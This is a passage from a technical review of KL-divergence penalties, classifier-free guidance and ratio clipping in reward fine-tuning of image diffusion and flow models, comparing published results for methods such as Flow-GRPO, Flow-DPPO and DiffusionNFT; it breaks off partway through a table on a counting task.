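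The experiments of Ping and colleagues also provide a rough test of whether divergence predicts quality. They trained two base models on GenEval2 alone, using five methods, and then measured PickScore and HPSv2 on unrelated prompts. Eight pairs of methods share a base model and type of sampler. The model with the lower divergence has the higher PickScore in all eight pairs and the higher HPSv2 in seven. On FLUX.2-Klein, for example, Flow-DPPO has a reported divergence of 0.00017 and a PickScore of 21.27, Flow-GRPO has 0.00077 and 20.84, and a variant called GRPO-Guard has 0.00107 and 18.45.

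This is encouraging, but the pairs are not independent, and the methods differ in more than their divergence. The evidence also comes from automatic scores. None of the four sweeps included human ratings of images from runs at different KL values, so they cannot show that the KL predicts human judgements of quality.

### Tracing a usable frontier

A developer can estimate the ideal frontier before training by drawing, say, 64 images per prompt from the base model, scoring them, and weighting each one by $e^{r/\beta}$. The weighted average reward estimates the exact optimum's reward at that β, and the unevenness of the weights gives its image-level KL. The estimate works while the KL is well below log 64 (about 4.2 nats), the value reached when a single image has all the weight. For a small target KL, the formula $\beta \approx \sqrt{V/(2\,\mathrm{KL})}$ gives a starting value directly.

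The training runs should then cover coefficients spaced by a constant factor, such as three, and the grid should extend until the best coefficient is not at either end. In the sweep on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best coefficient was the last one tested, and the sweep on Z-Image didn't include a penalty strong enough to be restrictive. Each coefficient needs several training seeds, because two single runs can differ by chance as much as two neighbouring coefficients do. If each run took as much compute as those by Jena and colleagues, eight coefficients with three seeds each would take 768 GPU-hours for one model and one reward.

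Every model has to generate images for the same prompts with the same sampler, number of steps and guidance weight. The KL divergence depends on the noise schedule, so if the runs used different schedules in training, the developer should recompute it for all of them on one stochastic sampler and state whether the figure is a sum or an average.

The horizontal axis is the measured KL, and the vertical axes are the proxy reward, several held-out rewards and diversity across seeds for the same prompt. Held-out rewards can share the proxy's errors, so simpler checks are also useful. Beltran-Velez and colleagues track the average brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness of the images, since reward hacking can push these to extremes. These statistics take almost no computation and need no learned scorer.

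Diversity needs its own plot because the KL does not determine it. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) compares methods on both KL and diversity. In one comparison, an existing method had a slightly better frontier than a simplified version when reward was plotted against the drift of the sampling steps, but not when it was plotted against DreamSim diversity.

The final comparison between coefficients should use runs at equal reward or equal KL. After the same number of updates, a strongly penalized run has usually moved less far from the pretrained model, so comparing runs at equal updates makes strong penalties look better on diversity and weak ones look better on reward.

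### Fixed coefficients, controllers and budgets

Developers commonly set the strength of the penalty by fixing β, adjusting it during training to reach a target KL, or maximizing the reward subject to a hard limit on the KL. In theory, all three methods lead to the same frontier between reward and KL, because the distribution with the highest expected reward and a KL of at most B is the reward-tilted distribution whose β makes the KL exactly B, provided the limit is tight enough to matter. The methods differ in what stays constant when the reward or the model changes.

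For small tilts with a fixed β, the KL divergence at the optimum is about V/(2β²), where V is the variance of the rewards for a prompt. Doubling the scale of the reward therefore quadruples the KL, and the model moves further on prompts where the scores vary widely. GRPO's normalization sets V to 1 for every prompt, so every prompt has about the same KL, 1/(2β²).

A controller measures the KL after each batch, raises β if the KL is above the target and lowers it if the KL is below. The formula suggests how large the correction should be:

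$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}}$$

If a run's KL is twice its target, β needs to be about 1.4 times larger. In practice β should change more gradually, because the network takes many updates to respond and a full correction at every batch would make the KL oscillate. A controller's advantage is that its target does not depend on the scale of the reward, though it still depends on the noise schedule and on averaging, which change the measured KL.

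The drawback appears when all the images for a prompt are about equally good and their scores differ only by noise. A fixed β then leaves the model close to the base. A controller that adjusts β for each prompt would keep lowering it until the model reached its target divergence, and all of that divergence would come from fitting the noise. GRPO's normalization has the same weakness.

A hard budget avoids this by setting a maximum instead of a target, but it does nothing to stop training from exploiting errors in the reward until the limit is reached. The budget must also be large enough for the task. Zhu and colleagues list a GenEval score of 0.63 for the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 0.95 for Flow-GRPO. Raising a success rate from 0.63 to 0.95 requires an image-level KL of at least 0.29 nats, and more if the failures are concentrated in prompts that the base model almost never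 gets right. The path KL is usually larger than the image-level KL.

Flow-DPPO's hard threshold limits the divergence of each update, which only loosely limits the final divergence from the base model. Divergence grows with the square of the shift, so 1,000 updates with divergence δ each add up to 1,000,000δ if they all shift the model in the same direction, but only 1,000δ if their directions are unrelated.

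Such a limit can still help training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Ping and colleagues found that a threshold of 10⁻⁵ made training less stable, while 10⁻⁷ slowed it at first but led to a slightly better final score. These thresholds are as hard to transfer as β. In their main experiments, Ping and colleagues set the threshold ten times higher for Coefficients-Preserving Sampling than for the Flow-GRPO sampler, because the two samplers scale the KL differently.

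## Classifier-free guidance and the measured divergence

Most image generators use classifier-free guidance, so a KL penalty computed only on the prompt-conditioned prediction measures the divergence of the unguided sampler, which few people use.

### How guidance scales the divergence

Write $v_c$ for the velocity predicted with the prompt and $v_\varnothing$ for the velocity predicted without it. With guidance weight w, the sampler follows

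$$\tilde v = w\,v_c - (w-1)\,v_\varnothing$$

If tuning changes the two predictions by $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_\varnothing$, the guided velocity changes by

$$\Delta\tilde v = w\,\Delta_c - (w-1)\,\Delta_\varnothing$$

If the unconditional prediction stays fixed, for example because it comes from a frozen copy of the base model, the squared difference is $w^2\|\Delta_c\|^2$. The KL divergence of a Gaussian step is proportional to this squared difference, so guidance multiplies the divergence by about 20 at w = 4.5 and about 56 at w = 7.5. A developer who penalizes the unguided difference with β = 0.01 and then samples at w = 4.5 has in effect applied a coefficient of about 0.0005 to the guided sampler.

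These factors hold at a given noisy state, but the path KL averages over the states a sampler visits. Guided and unguided samplers visit different states, so the ratio of their path KLs can differ from w².

Usually the unconditional prediction moves too, because the same weights produce both. It is the network's output for an empty prompt, and a LoRA update trained on real prompts changes that output as well. If the two changes have equal size and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ, the factor becomes

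$$1 + 2w(w-1)(1-\rho)$$

| Cosine ρ | Factor at w = 4.5 | Factor at w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 16.8 | 49.8 |
| 0 | 32.5 | 98.5 |

Guidance greatly amplifies changes that depend on the prompt, but not changes that ignore it, such as a general shift to brighter colours. If only the unconditional prediction moves, guidance multiplies the squared change by (w − 1)², or about 12 at w = 4.5, while a penalty on the conditional prediction stays at zero.

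### Where guidance enters

A reported divergence is hard to interpret unless the paper states the guidance weight used in training-time sampling, the training loss, the KL term and evaluation. These choices vary widely. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used no guidance in *DiffusionNFT*. Zhu and colleagues tuned an unguided model but penalized its distance from the guided base model. Question marks in the table stand for unconfirmed settings.

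| Method | Sampling in training | Training loss | KL term toward the base model | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in the DDPO paper | Guided | Guided | None | ? |
| DRaFT-1, as run by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues | Unguided | Unguided | None | w = 1, 2 and 5 |
| Flow-GRPO | Guided | ? | ? | Guided |
| Adjoint matching | Unguided | Unguided | Unguided | w = 1, 2 and 5 |
| DiffusionNFT | Unguided | Unguided | None in the paper, small in the code | Unguided |
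| Centered reward distillation (Zhu and colleagues) | Unguided | Unguided | Unguided tuned model against the base at w = 4.5 | w = 1, 1.5 and 3 |

The DRaFT-1 row describes a rerun, and the original DRaFT experiments may have used other settings. Flow-GRPO's published KL term compares the actual sampling steps of two models. If the code follows that formula and samples with guidance, the KL term is computed with guidance too.

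### Guidance absorbed into the weights

Guidance can also make reward tuning look more effective than it is. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$ is proportional to $p(c\mid x)$, the probability of the prompt c given the image x. Guidance pushes each step further along the gradient of the log of this ratio, so it acts like tuning on the reward $\log p(c\mid x)$ with β = 1/(w − 1). This is generally only an approximate match, because guidance applies the ratio separately at each noise level.

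Guidance and reward tuning can produce exactly the same distribution when each picture is a single number drawn from a Gaussian. Suppose the base model's pictures have mean 0 without a prompt and 0.5 with one, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Guidance at w = 4.5 moves the mean to 2.25. Tuning the conditional model with β = 0.57, on a reward equal to the picture's value, also moves the mean to 2.25 without guidance. The tuned model's KL divergence is 1.53 nats from the unguided base model with the prompt and zero from the guided one.

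If a user turns guidance on for the tuned model but keeps the old unconditional prediction, the mean rises to 10.1. The divergence from the guided base model is then 31 nats, about 20 times the 1.53 nats without guidance. If tuning had also shifted the unconditional mean by 1.75, the guided mean would be 4.0 and the divergence would still be 1.53 nats.

Results from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium illustrate how large the effect can be in a real model. Zheng, Chen and colleagues tuned it on five rewards at once and reported the base model's scores with and without guidance. The last column is the gain from guidance alone divided by the tuned model's gain over the unguided base.

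| Score | Base, unguided | Base, guided | Tuned, unguided | Share matched by guidance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClipScore (proxy) | 0.237 | 0.285 | 0.293 | 86% |
| Text accuracy (proxy) | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 59% |
| GenEval (proxy) | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 56% |
| PickScore (proxy) | 20.51 | 22.34 | 23.80 | 56% |
| ImageReward (held-out) | -0.58 | 0.85 | 1.49 | 69% |
| Aesthetic score (held-out) | 5.13 | 5.36 | 6.01 | 26% |

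Guidance accounts for most of the gain in ClipScore, which measures only how well an image fits its prompt. Its share is smallest for the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt. The comparison with $\log p(c\mid x)$ predicts this pattern. These shares are the part of each gain that a comparison with the unguided base would wrongly credit to the reward. They do not prove that the network learned to imitate guidance, since it could have reached the same scores in another way. The tuned model still beats the guided base on every score in the table, so guidance cannot explain the whole improvement.

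The paper's headline result, from a separate run on GenEval alone, is a rise from the unguided score of 0.24 to 0.98. Flow-GRPO started from the guided score of 0.63 and reached 0.95. The minimum divergence also depends on the baseline. If we treat the GenEval score as a success rate, reaching 0.98 requires an image-level KL of at least 1.31 nats from the unguided base model and at least 0.37 nats from the guided one.

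### Tuning without guidance

Tuning without guidance is useful even when part of the gain comes from the model absorbing the effect of guidance. A guided sampler evaluates the network twice at every step, so a model that does as well without guidance needs half as many evaluations per image. Training is also simpler because the developer has only one prediction to optimize. Zheng, Chen and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time, although the two methods also use different losses and samplers.

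DiffusionNFT builds a form of guidance into its training target. For an earlier version of the model with velocity $v_{\text{old}}$, the ideal solution of its loss is

$$v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2\alpha}{b}\,(v_+ - v_{\text{old}})$$

Here $v_+$ is the velocity of a model that would generate only the high-reward images, α is the probability that the current noisy image leads to a high reward, and b is a strength setting (the paper calls it β, but it is not a KL coefficient). The equation is the guidance formula with $v_{\text{old}}$ in place of the unconditional prediction, $v_+$ in place of the conditional one, and 2α/b as the guidance weight. Training updates the weights to include this extrapolation, and the next round starts from the resulting model. Zheng, Chen and colleagues conclude that reward tuning can learn or replace the effect of guidance.

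Whether it does so depends on the reward. The table compares models tuned only on text rendering. Advantage weighted matching (AWM) is another method that trains on noised copies of finished images. The first row comes from the DiffusionNFT paper and the others from Zhu and colleagues, who measured the last three scores on the same DrawBench prompt set.

| Model | Text accuracy | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
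|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unguided | 0.12 | -0.58 | 20.51 | 0.204 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | -0.81 | 20.53 | 0.196 |
| AWM without guidance | 0.97 | -0.64 | 20.82 | 0.203 |
| Base, guided | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
| AWM with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 22.36 | 0.283 |
| Centered reward distillation | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 0.281 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the low held-out scores of DiffusionNFT and unguided AWM to reward hacking. These scores are far below those of the guided base model but close to those of the unguided base model. If both fine-tuned models were sampled without guidance, as is usual for these methods, much of the apparent damage comes from the missing guidance. A reward for correct letters does little to teach a model the other improvements that guidance supplied. The guided AWM run supports this reading, since it has nearly the same text accuracy and its held-out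 scores are slightly above those of the guided base model.

Fine-tuning probably also does some real damage. DiffusionNFT scores lower on ImageReward than the unguided base model, and Zhu and colleagues report that its images have uniform backgrounds or blurred regions around the text. They also chose early checkpoints of DiffusionNFT and AWM to limit reward hacking, so longer runs might look worse.

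By contrast, DiffusionNFT trained on GenEval reached an ImageReward of 0.63, much closer to the guided base model's 0.87 than to the unguided base model's -0.58. GenEval rewards a model for drawing the objects in the prompt, which guidance also encourages.

Centered reward distillation supplies the missing guidance through its KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues argue that the unguided base model is too weak to serve as an anchor, because a strong penalty would pull the tuned model toward its poor images. The falling quality ratings in the KL sweep on Z-Image fit this argument. Their penalty is

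$$\|v_\theta(x_t, c) - \tilde v_{\text{base}}(x_t, c)\|^2$$

with guidance at w = 4.5 in the second term. It is already positive before training starts, when it equals $(w-1)^2\|v_c - v_\varnothing\|^2$, so it pushes the network toward guided predictions from the first update. Without a reward, the method would simply distil guidance into the weights. In the text run, its held-out scores ended almost exactly at those of the guided base. The method clearly taught the model to spell without lowering these scores, but comparing it with DiffusionNFT mixes two effects, restraint and distilled guidance.

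### Adding guidance after tuning

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned only the conditional model and then sampled from it with guidance, using an unconditional image model for the second prediction. They call this unprincipled, but add that it is generally unclear what distribution a guided model samples from. The table gives their adjoint matching results with deterministic sampling. Their guidance weights equal w − 1 in the notation used here, because they write the formula differently.

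| Reward multiplier λ | Guidance w | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity (DreamSim × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 33.05 | 24.81 | 32.67 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 33.50 | 24.97 | 25.83 |
| 12,500 | 1 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |
| 12,500 | 2 | 33.10 | 25.61 | 28.86 |
| 12,500 | 5 | 33.48 | 25.50 | 23.48 |

At λ = 12,500, guidance at w = 5 removes 37% of the tuned model's diversity, slightly more than the 34% that tuning removed from the unguided base. Most of the benefit of guidance is present by w = 2. Raising w from 2 to 5 adds less than half a point of ClipScore and almost nothing to HPSv2, but lowers diversity by another five to seven points.

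Guidance also improves prompt adherence much more than a larger reward multiplier does. From the unguided model at λ = 1,000, raising λ to 12,500 adds 1.2 points of HPSv2 and 0.24 of ClipScore, and lowers diversity by six points. Setting w = 2 instead adds 1.5 points of HPSv2 and 1.6 of ClipScore, and lowers diversity by ten points. Raising λ therefore loses less diversity per point of HPSv2, which suits a developer who mainly wants images that people prefer, while guidance suits one who needs close adherence to the prompt.

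Strong guidance can harm a model that fine-tuning has already moved far from the base model. For DRaFT-1 after 4,000 iterations, raising w from 2 to 5 lowered ImageReward from 1.30 to 1.17, HPSv2 from 24.7 to 23.2 and diversity from 21.5 to 18.5, with no gain in ClipScore. The harm was milder for the text model of Zhu and colleagues, which had partly learned the effect of guidance during training. Its accuracy stayed at 0.92 at w = 1.5 but fell to 0.87 at w = 3, even though ImageReward kept rising.

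### Guidance-matched baselines

A fair test of reward tuning is to sample both the base model and the tuned model at several guidance weights and plot reward against diversity for each. If the two curves coincide, tuning has only changed which guidance weight gives which result. Tuning has improved the trade-off where the tuned model's curve shows more reward at the same diversity. The main result tables for DiffusionNFT and centered reward distillation contain no diversity scores, so they cannot show whether either method improves the trade-off.

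A developer can also estimate how much guidance the weights have absorbed. At noisy states from the tuned model's own sampling paths, the guidance weight that brings the base model closest to the tuned prediction $v_\theta$ is

$$\hat w = 1 + \frac{\sum\,(v_\theta - v_c)\cdot(v_c - v_\varnothing)}{\sum\,\|v_c - v_\varnothing\|^2}$$

Here $v_c$ and $v_\varnothing$ come from the base model, and the sums run over the sampled states. In the Gaussian example, the estimate is exactly 4.5. The squared distance that remains at $\hat w$ is the part of the change that guidance cannot explain. The estimate needs two extra runs of the base network per state and no further training. It may vary with the noise level, so it is worth computing separately for several values of t.

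## Keeping or dropping the KL term in group-relative reinforcement learning

GRPO methods for image models can restrain training by clipping each update and by penalizing the KL divergence from a reference model. Some developers set the penalty to zero and rely on clipping alone. Clipping limits how fast the model changes, but the model can still move far from the base over many updates.

### The Flow-GRPO objective

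Liu and colleagues sample a group of G = 24 images for each prompt. The advantage $A^i$ of image i is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

In a group of four images with text-reading scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Scores of 0.96, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.94 give the same advantages, so they do not shrink as the scores converge. The advantages are zero only when every image in a group has the same score, which is common late in training with a rule-based reward but almost never happens with a learned one.

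Every denoising step of an image gets that image's advantage. Let $u_t^i$ be the probability of a step under the current model divided by its probability under the previous iterate, the model that generated the images. Let $D_t^i$ be the closed-form KL divergence of that step from the reference model. With T steps and a clipping threshold η, the objective is the average over prompts of

$$\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t}\Big[\min\big(u_t^i A^i,\;\text{clip}(u_t^i,\,1-\eta,\,1+\eta)\,A^i\big) - \beta\,D_t^i\Big]$$

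A step stops contributing a reward gradient once $u_t^i$ exceeds 1 + η for an image with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − η for one with a negative advantage, because the first term then stops growing.

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, because the current model is still identical to the previous iterate, so every ratio is 1. It matters only when the developer splits a batch of images across several gradient steps or reuses the batch.

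### Speed and destination

A one-dimensional example shows how clipping differs from a KL penalty. Suppose the model's output is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the reward rises by 1 for every unit the mean moves to the right, and clipping limits each round of training to a shift of 0.1. After 100 rounds, the mean has moved by 10 and the KL divergence from the base model is 50 nats. Clipping limits the shift per round but not the total, so another 100 rounds could move the mean further.

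With a KL penalty added at β = 0.5, a shift of x gives a reward of x and a penalty of 0.5 × x²/2, so the best shift is 2, where the KL is 2 nats. The model reaches this shift after about 20 rounds and stays there however long training continues.

A theorem in the Flow-DPPO paper makes the purpose of limiting updates precise. Ping and colleagues prove that if rewards never exceed ξ in size and the sampler takes N steps, the expected reward rises by at least the improvement predicted from the old images, minus

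$$2\,\xi\,N(N-1)\,\mathrm{TV}^2$$

Here TV is the largest total variation distance between the new and old distributions at any step. With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the subtracted term stays below 0.01 only if TV is at most 0.0075. For a Gaussian step, that limit corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats.

The guarantee applies to the proxy reward. Small, reliable updates steadily raise the score, but if the score is faulty, they also move the model toward images that exploit the fault.

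### How ratio clipping fails

Clipping can fail to limit even single updates. According to Ping and colleagues, GRPO-Guard found that the ratios in flow models shift systematically below 1, so a clipping range centred on 1 blocks too many updates from images with negative advantages and too few from images with positive ones.

The Gaussian formula explains why the mean ratio falls below 1. If a step's divergence from the previous iterate is D, the log-ratio has mean −D and standard deviation $\sqrt{2D}$. The exact ratio still averages 1, because a few very large values offset many small ones. But Ping and colleagues use a clipping threshold of 10⁻⁴ for Flow-GRPO, which makes sense only if the code averages the log-ratio over the coordinates of the latent image. This averaging removes the rare large values that would keep the mean at 1.

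Suppose the latent has 65,536 coordinates and an update changes the policy at one denoising step by a KL divergence of 10 nats. The log-ratio averaged over coordinates then has mean −0.00015 and standard deviation 0.00007. The table shows how often clipping takes effect at a threshold of 10⁻⁴.

| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios as computed | 0.01% | 78% |
| Ratios recentred on 1 | 7% | 7% |

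Without recentring, the model keeps moving toward high-scoring images and learns little from low-scoring ones. The reward can still rise, so a developer watching only the reward curve would not notice this.

GRPO-Guard corrects the shift by normalizing the ratios. Ping and colleagues accept that this addresses the shift, but object that it leaves the underlying problem, which is that the ratio is noisy. Flow-DPPO therefore uses the exact divergence instead of the ratio.

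The paper compares these methods by training three base models on GenEval2 alone. It lists no KL coefficient for these runs and uses β = 0 as the baseline in a later test, so the runs probably had no KL penalty toward the reference model. The last column gives HPSv2 scores on unrelated prompts.

| Base model | Method | GenEval2 (proxy) | HPSv2 (held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Untuned | 12.4 | 0.210 |
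| | Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 0.206 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 0.214 |
| | Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 0.253 |
| FLUX.2-Klein (9 billion parameters) | Untuned | 25.4 | 0.230 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 0.280 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 0.167 |
| | Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 0.285 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Untuned | 23.3 | 0.304 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 87.8 | 0.311 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 87.6 | 0.276 |
| | Flow-DPPO | 90.7 | 0.300 |

Recentring greatly improved training on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On the two FLUX models, it gave no higher reward than ordinary clipping, and the HPSv2 score fell well below that of the untuned model. Improving the clipping therefore does not protect abilities that the reward does not measure. The figures for GRPO-Guard come from a paper that promotes a competing method, and each is a single value without an error estimate.

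Flow-DPPO did better on both columns in most cases, perhaps because it measures the divergence exactly, but it may also have had a much tighter limit. If the code also averages the divergence over coordinates, Flow-DPPO's threshold of 10⁻⁷ on Stable Diffusion 3.5 corresponds to about 0.007 nats per step, while a ratio threshold of 10⁻⁴ rarely acts below 2 nats.

Flow-DPPO's advantage over ratio clipping was clearest when Ping and colleagues trained on each batch of images twice instead of once. Reusing the images reduces sampling, but the model moves further from the version that generated them. Runs with ratio clipping levelled off or got worse, while runs with Flow-DPPO kept improving.

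Even an exact limit on each update does not bound the total drift from the base model. With Coefficients-Preserving Sampling on FLUX.2-Klein, Flow-DPPO ended with a reported divergence from the base model of 0.00068, compared with 0.00024 for ordinary clipping. Its GenEval2 score was also higher, at 92.6 compared with 82.7.

### The Flow-GRPO ablation

The best-known evidence for keeping the penalty comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without it on three rewards. They chose β values that kept the divergence small and nearly constant during training, 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.01 for PickScore. The five scores on the right are for general prompts from DrawBench.

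| Training reward | β | Reward on test prompts | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | 0 | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | 0.04 | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text rendering | 0 | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text rendering | 0.04 | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
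| PickScore | 0 | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | 0.01 | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

Without the KL penalty (β = 0), all five general scores fell below the untuned model's under both rule-based rewards. With the penalty, three of the five rose above the untuned model's, and the other two fell only slightly.

The PickScore runs look different. The untuned model scores 21.72 on the PickScore test prompts, so the penalized run kept 94% of the unpenalized run's gain. Its general scores are no better overall than the unpenalized run's. From the table alone, a developer could reasonably drop the term. The reason to keep it is that diversity collapses without it, which Liu and colleagues show in example images but do not measure. The comparison also does not establish that the penalty preserves the base model's full variety. Passaro and colleagues measured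 low diversity in a Flow-GRPO checkpoint, which suggests that it does not.

The table gives one value for each setting, with no repeated runs and no human ratings. The GenEval result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the DeQA rating fell by 1.30 points without the penalty and by 0.06 with it. The differences between the two PickScore runs are small and could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues plot the extra training time that the penalty requires but do not give the number of extra steps. They also report that some prompts still produced reward hacking with the penalty.

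### Later tests of the penalty

Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *dFlowGRPO*, extended the method to discrete flow models, which generate an image as a grid of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Their base model, FUDOKI, uses 576 tokens for a 384 × 384 pixel image. They trained it on GenEval with β = 0 and β = 0.01.

The two runs learned at a similar pace, and both reached 0.93 after 3,300 steps. On DrawBench, the penalized model scored significantly better on most of the other automatic measures. The penalty therefore seems to have improved general quality without slowing training, unlike in the Flow-GRPO runs.

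The formula for this penalty makes the result harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues estimate the divergence as

$$u - \log u - 1$$

where u is the probability ratio of a whole step, raised to the power 1/576. In the published formula, this is the ratio to the previous iterate, although the term is supposed to measure divergence from the reference model. If the code follows the formula, the penalty is only another limit on update size. It would have no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, because the expression has zero slope at u = 1.

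The formula may be a misprint, but if the code uses the reference model, the penalty is very weak. For small changes, the exponent divides the reward gradient by 576 and the penalty by 576², so β = 0.01 acts like a coefficient of about 0.00002 on the ordinary divergence of a step. Either way, the experiment is poor evidence of how strong a reference penalty must be to be useful.

Ping and colleagues swept three KL coefficients while training FLUX.2-Klein on GenEval2, CLIP score, PickScore and HPSv2 together. They computed a separate advantage for each reward and weighted all four equally. A coefficient of 0.001 worked better than no penalty.

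Without the KL penalty, PickScore and HPSv2 rose quickly at the start, which Ping and colleagues interpret as early reward hacking. They argue that the penalty restrained this rise and so balanced the gradients of the four rewards. This explanation is plausible because a change of style can raise a preference score quickly, whereas learning to place and count objects takes longer. For this comparison, the paper shows only training curves of automatic scores, with no repeated runs.

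### The case for dropping the term

A reference penalty requires the reference model's prediction at every noisy state used in training. If the developer tunes all the weights, this means keeping a second, frozen copy of the network in memory. For a 9-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight, the copy takes 18 gigabytes.

LoRA needs no second copy of the model, so the memory argument against the KL term mostly disappears. Liu, Ping and Wan and their colleagues all use LoRA. The term still requires extra computation. For each step, Flow-GRPO runs the network forward once to generate the image, then forward and backward to train on it. If a backward pass takes one to two times as long as a forward pass, an extra forward pass through the reference model adds about a quarter to a third to the computing time. Ping and colleagues add noise at only three of 14 steps on FLUX.2-Klein, so a penalty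 on those steps would add about 15%. Both increases are smaller when the time spent scoring images is counted.

Flow-DPPO limits updates without this overhead. It measures divergence from the previous iterate, whose predictions are already available from sampling, so it needs no additional run of the network.

The slower learning in Flow-GRPO is a more serious drawback, particularly if a developer plans to stop training early anyway. But wall-clock time to a given reward is misleading when the faster run gets there with worse images, so a developer would also have to compare the two runs at equal held-out quality.

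A third objection is that the base model may be a poor anchor, as the unguided base probably was in the Z-Image sweep. A fixed anchor also restrains some skills much more than others. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval's position prompts from 0.24 to 0.99. If we treat the scores as success rates, this requires an image-level KL of at least 1.36 nats. The score on colour prompts rose from 0.81 to 0.92, which requires only 0.05 nats.

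Flow-GRPO reached these scores with the KL penalty on, so the penalty did not prevent the model from learning a task it usually got wrong. The objection is stronger for tasks that the base model almost never gets right and for long runs, where useful changes keep increasing the divergence. A developer can also update the reference to a later snapshot or train on real images instead, so a poor reference model is not necessarily a reason to train without regularization.

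Published methods differ on whether to include the KL term. The objective in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a KL penalty toward the reference model, while the generic GRPO recipe in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* uses only clipping. Like Flow-GRPO, which appeared in the same month, DanceGRPO adds noise to a flow model's sampler and clips the probability ratios.

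A published objective can include the KL penalty even if the training run did not use it, since the penalty's coefficient β can be set to zero. Wan and colleagues include the penalty in their objective but trained their main image models without it. They used β = 0.01 when they trained the same base model to answer science questions.

Wan and colleagues' main results are the best support for dropping the KL term. The model they trained on GenEval without a penalty improved on five of six other measures on DrawBench, with only a small drop in the aesthetic score, whereas Flow-GRPO's unpenalized model got worse on every measure. One likely reason for the difference is that Wan and colleagues trained without classifier-free guidance, which raises FUDOKI's GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.77. A weak, unguided model can improve on general measures even if training also does some damage.

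### Which rewards need the penalty

The case for keeping the KL term is strongest when the reward is narrow and rule-based. A text-reading reward, for example, doesn't measure texture, lighting or composition, so only the KL penalty protects these qualities during training. Liu and colleagues found the largest declines in image quality under such rewards, and the penalty prevented most of them with almost no reduction in final reward.

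A learned preference score rewards image quality, so automatic ratings can stay high without a KL penalty. Wan and colleagues trained FUDOKI on PickScore with β = 0 and raised the score from 20.87 to 23.00. The other five measures they report on DrawBench also improved. But these measures rate images one at a time, as did those that failed to detect the collapse in the unpenalized Flow-GRPO run. A developer who drops the penalty with a preference reward therefore needs to compare images from different seeds to check for a similar collapse.

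Training on a mixture of rewards can provide some of the protection that the KL penalty gives. Ping and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on GenEval2 alone and on the equal mixture of four rewards. The last column gives each run's divergence from the base model, which can be compared only between runs on the same model.

| Base model | Training reward | GenEval2 | PickScore, unrelated prompts | HPSv2, unrelated prompts | Reported divergence |
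|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval2 alone | 56.6 | 19.33 | 0.206 | 0.00234 |
| | Mixture | 39.9 | 22.07 | 0.349 | 0.00381 |
| FLUX.2-Klein | GenEval2 alone | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 | 0.00077 |
| | Mixture | 46.8 | 22.62 | 0.357 | 0.00079 |

The mixture raised both preference scores, although the models ended no closer to the base model. It also lowered the final GenEval2 score by 17 points on one model and 38 on the other. High PickScore and HPSv2 values on new prompts show that the gains carry over to other subjects. But both scorers also supplied the training rewards in these runs, so these values can't be used to detect errors in the scorers.

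The mixture of four rewards also did not make training stable. One ratio-clipped run on FLUX.2-Klein with Coefficients-Preserving Sampling collapsed at epoch 480. None of the four rewards measures variety across seeds, so training with this kind of mixture still relies on the KL penalty or some other restraint to preserve diversity.

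## Moving the reference model and penalizing only some samples

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to a KL penalty toward a fixed base model. As the tuned model improves, its divergence from the base model grows, so the penalty comes to dominate the loss and learning slows. The penalty also discourages good images that the base model rarely makes, because when two images have equal rewards, the reward-tilted distribution favours the one the base model makes more often. *GARDO* therefore resets the reference model to the current model from time to time and penalizes only the images whose reward looks suspicious.

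### Slow learning or a real barrier

He et al. illustrate the complaint with a counting task. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects, then asked it for ten or eleven, which the base model almost never gets right.

| Training (2,000 steps) | One to nine objects | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
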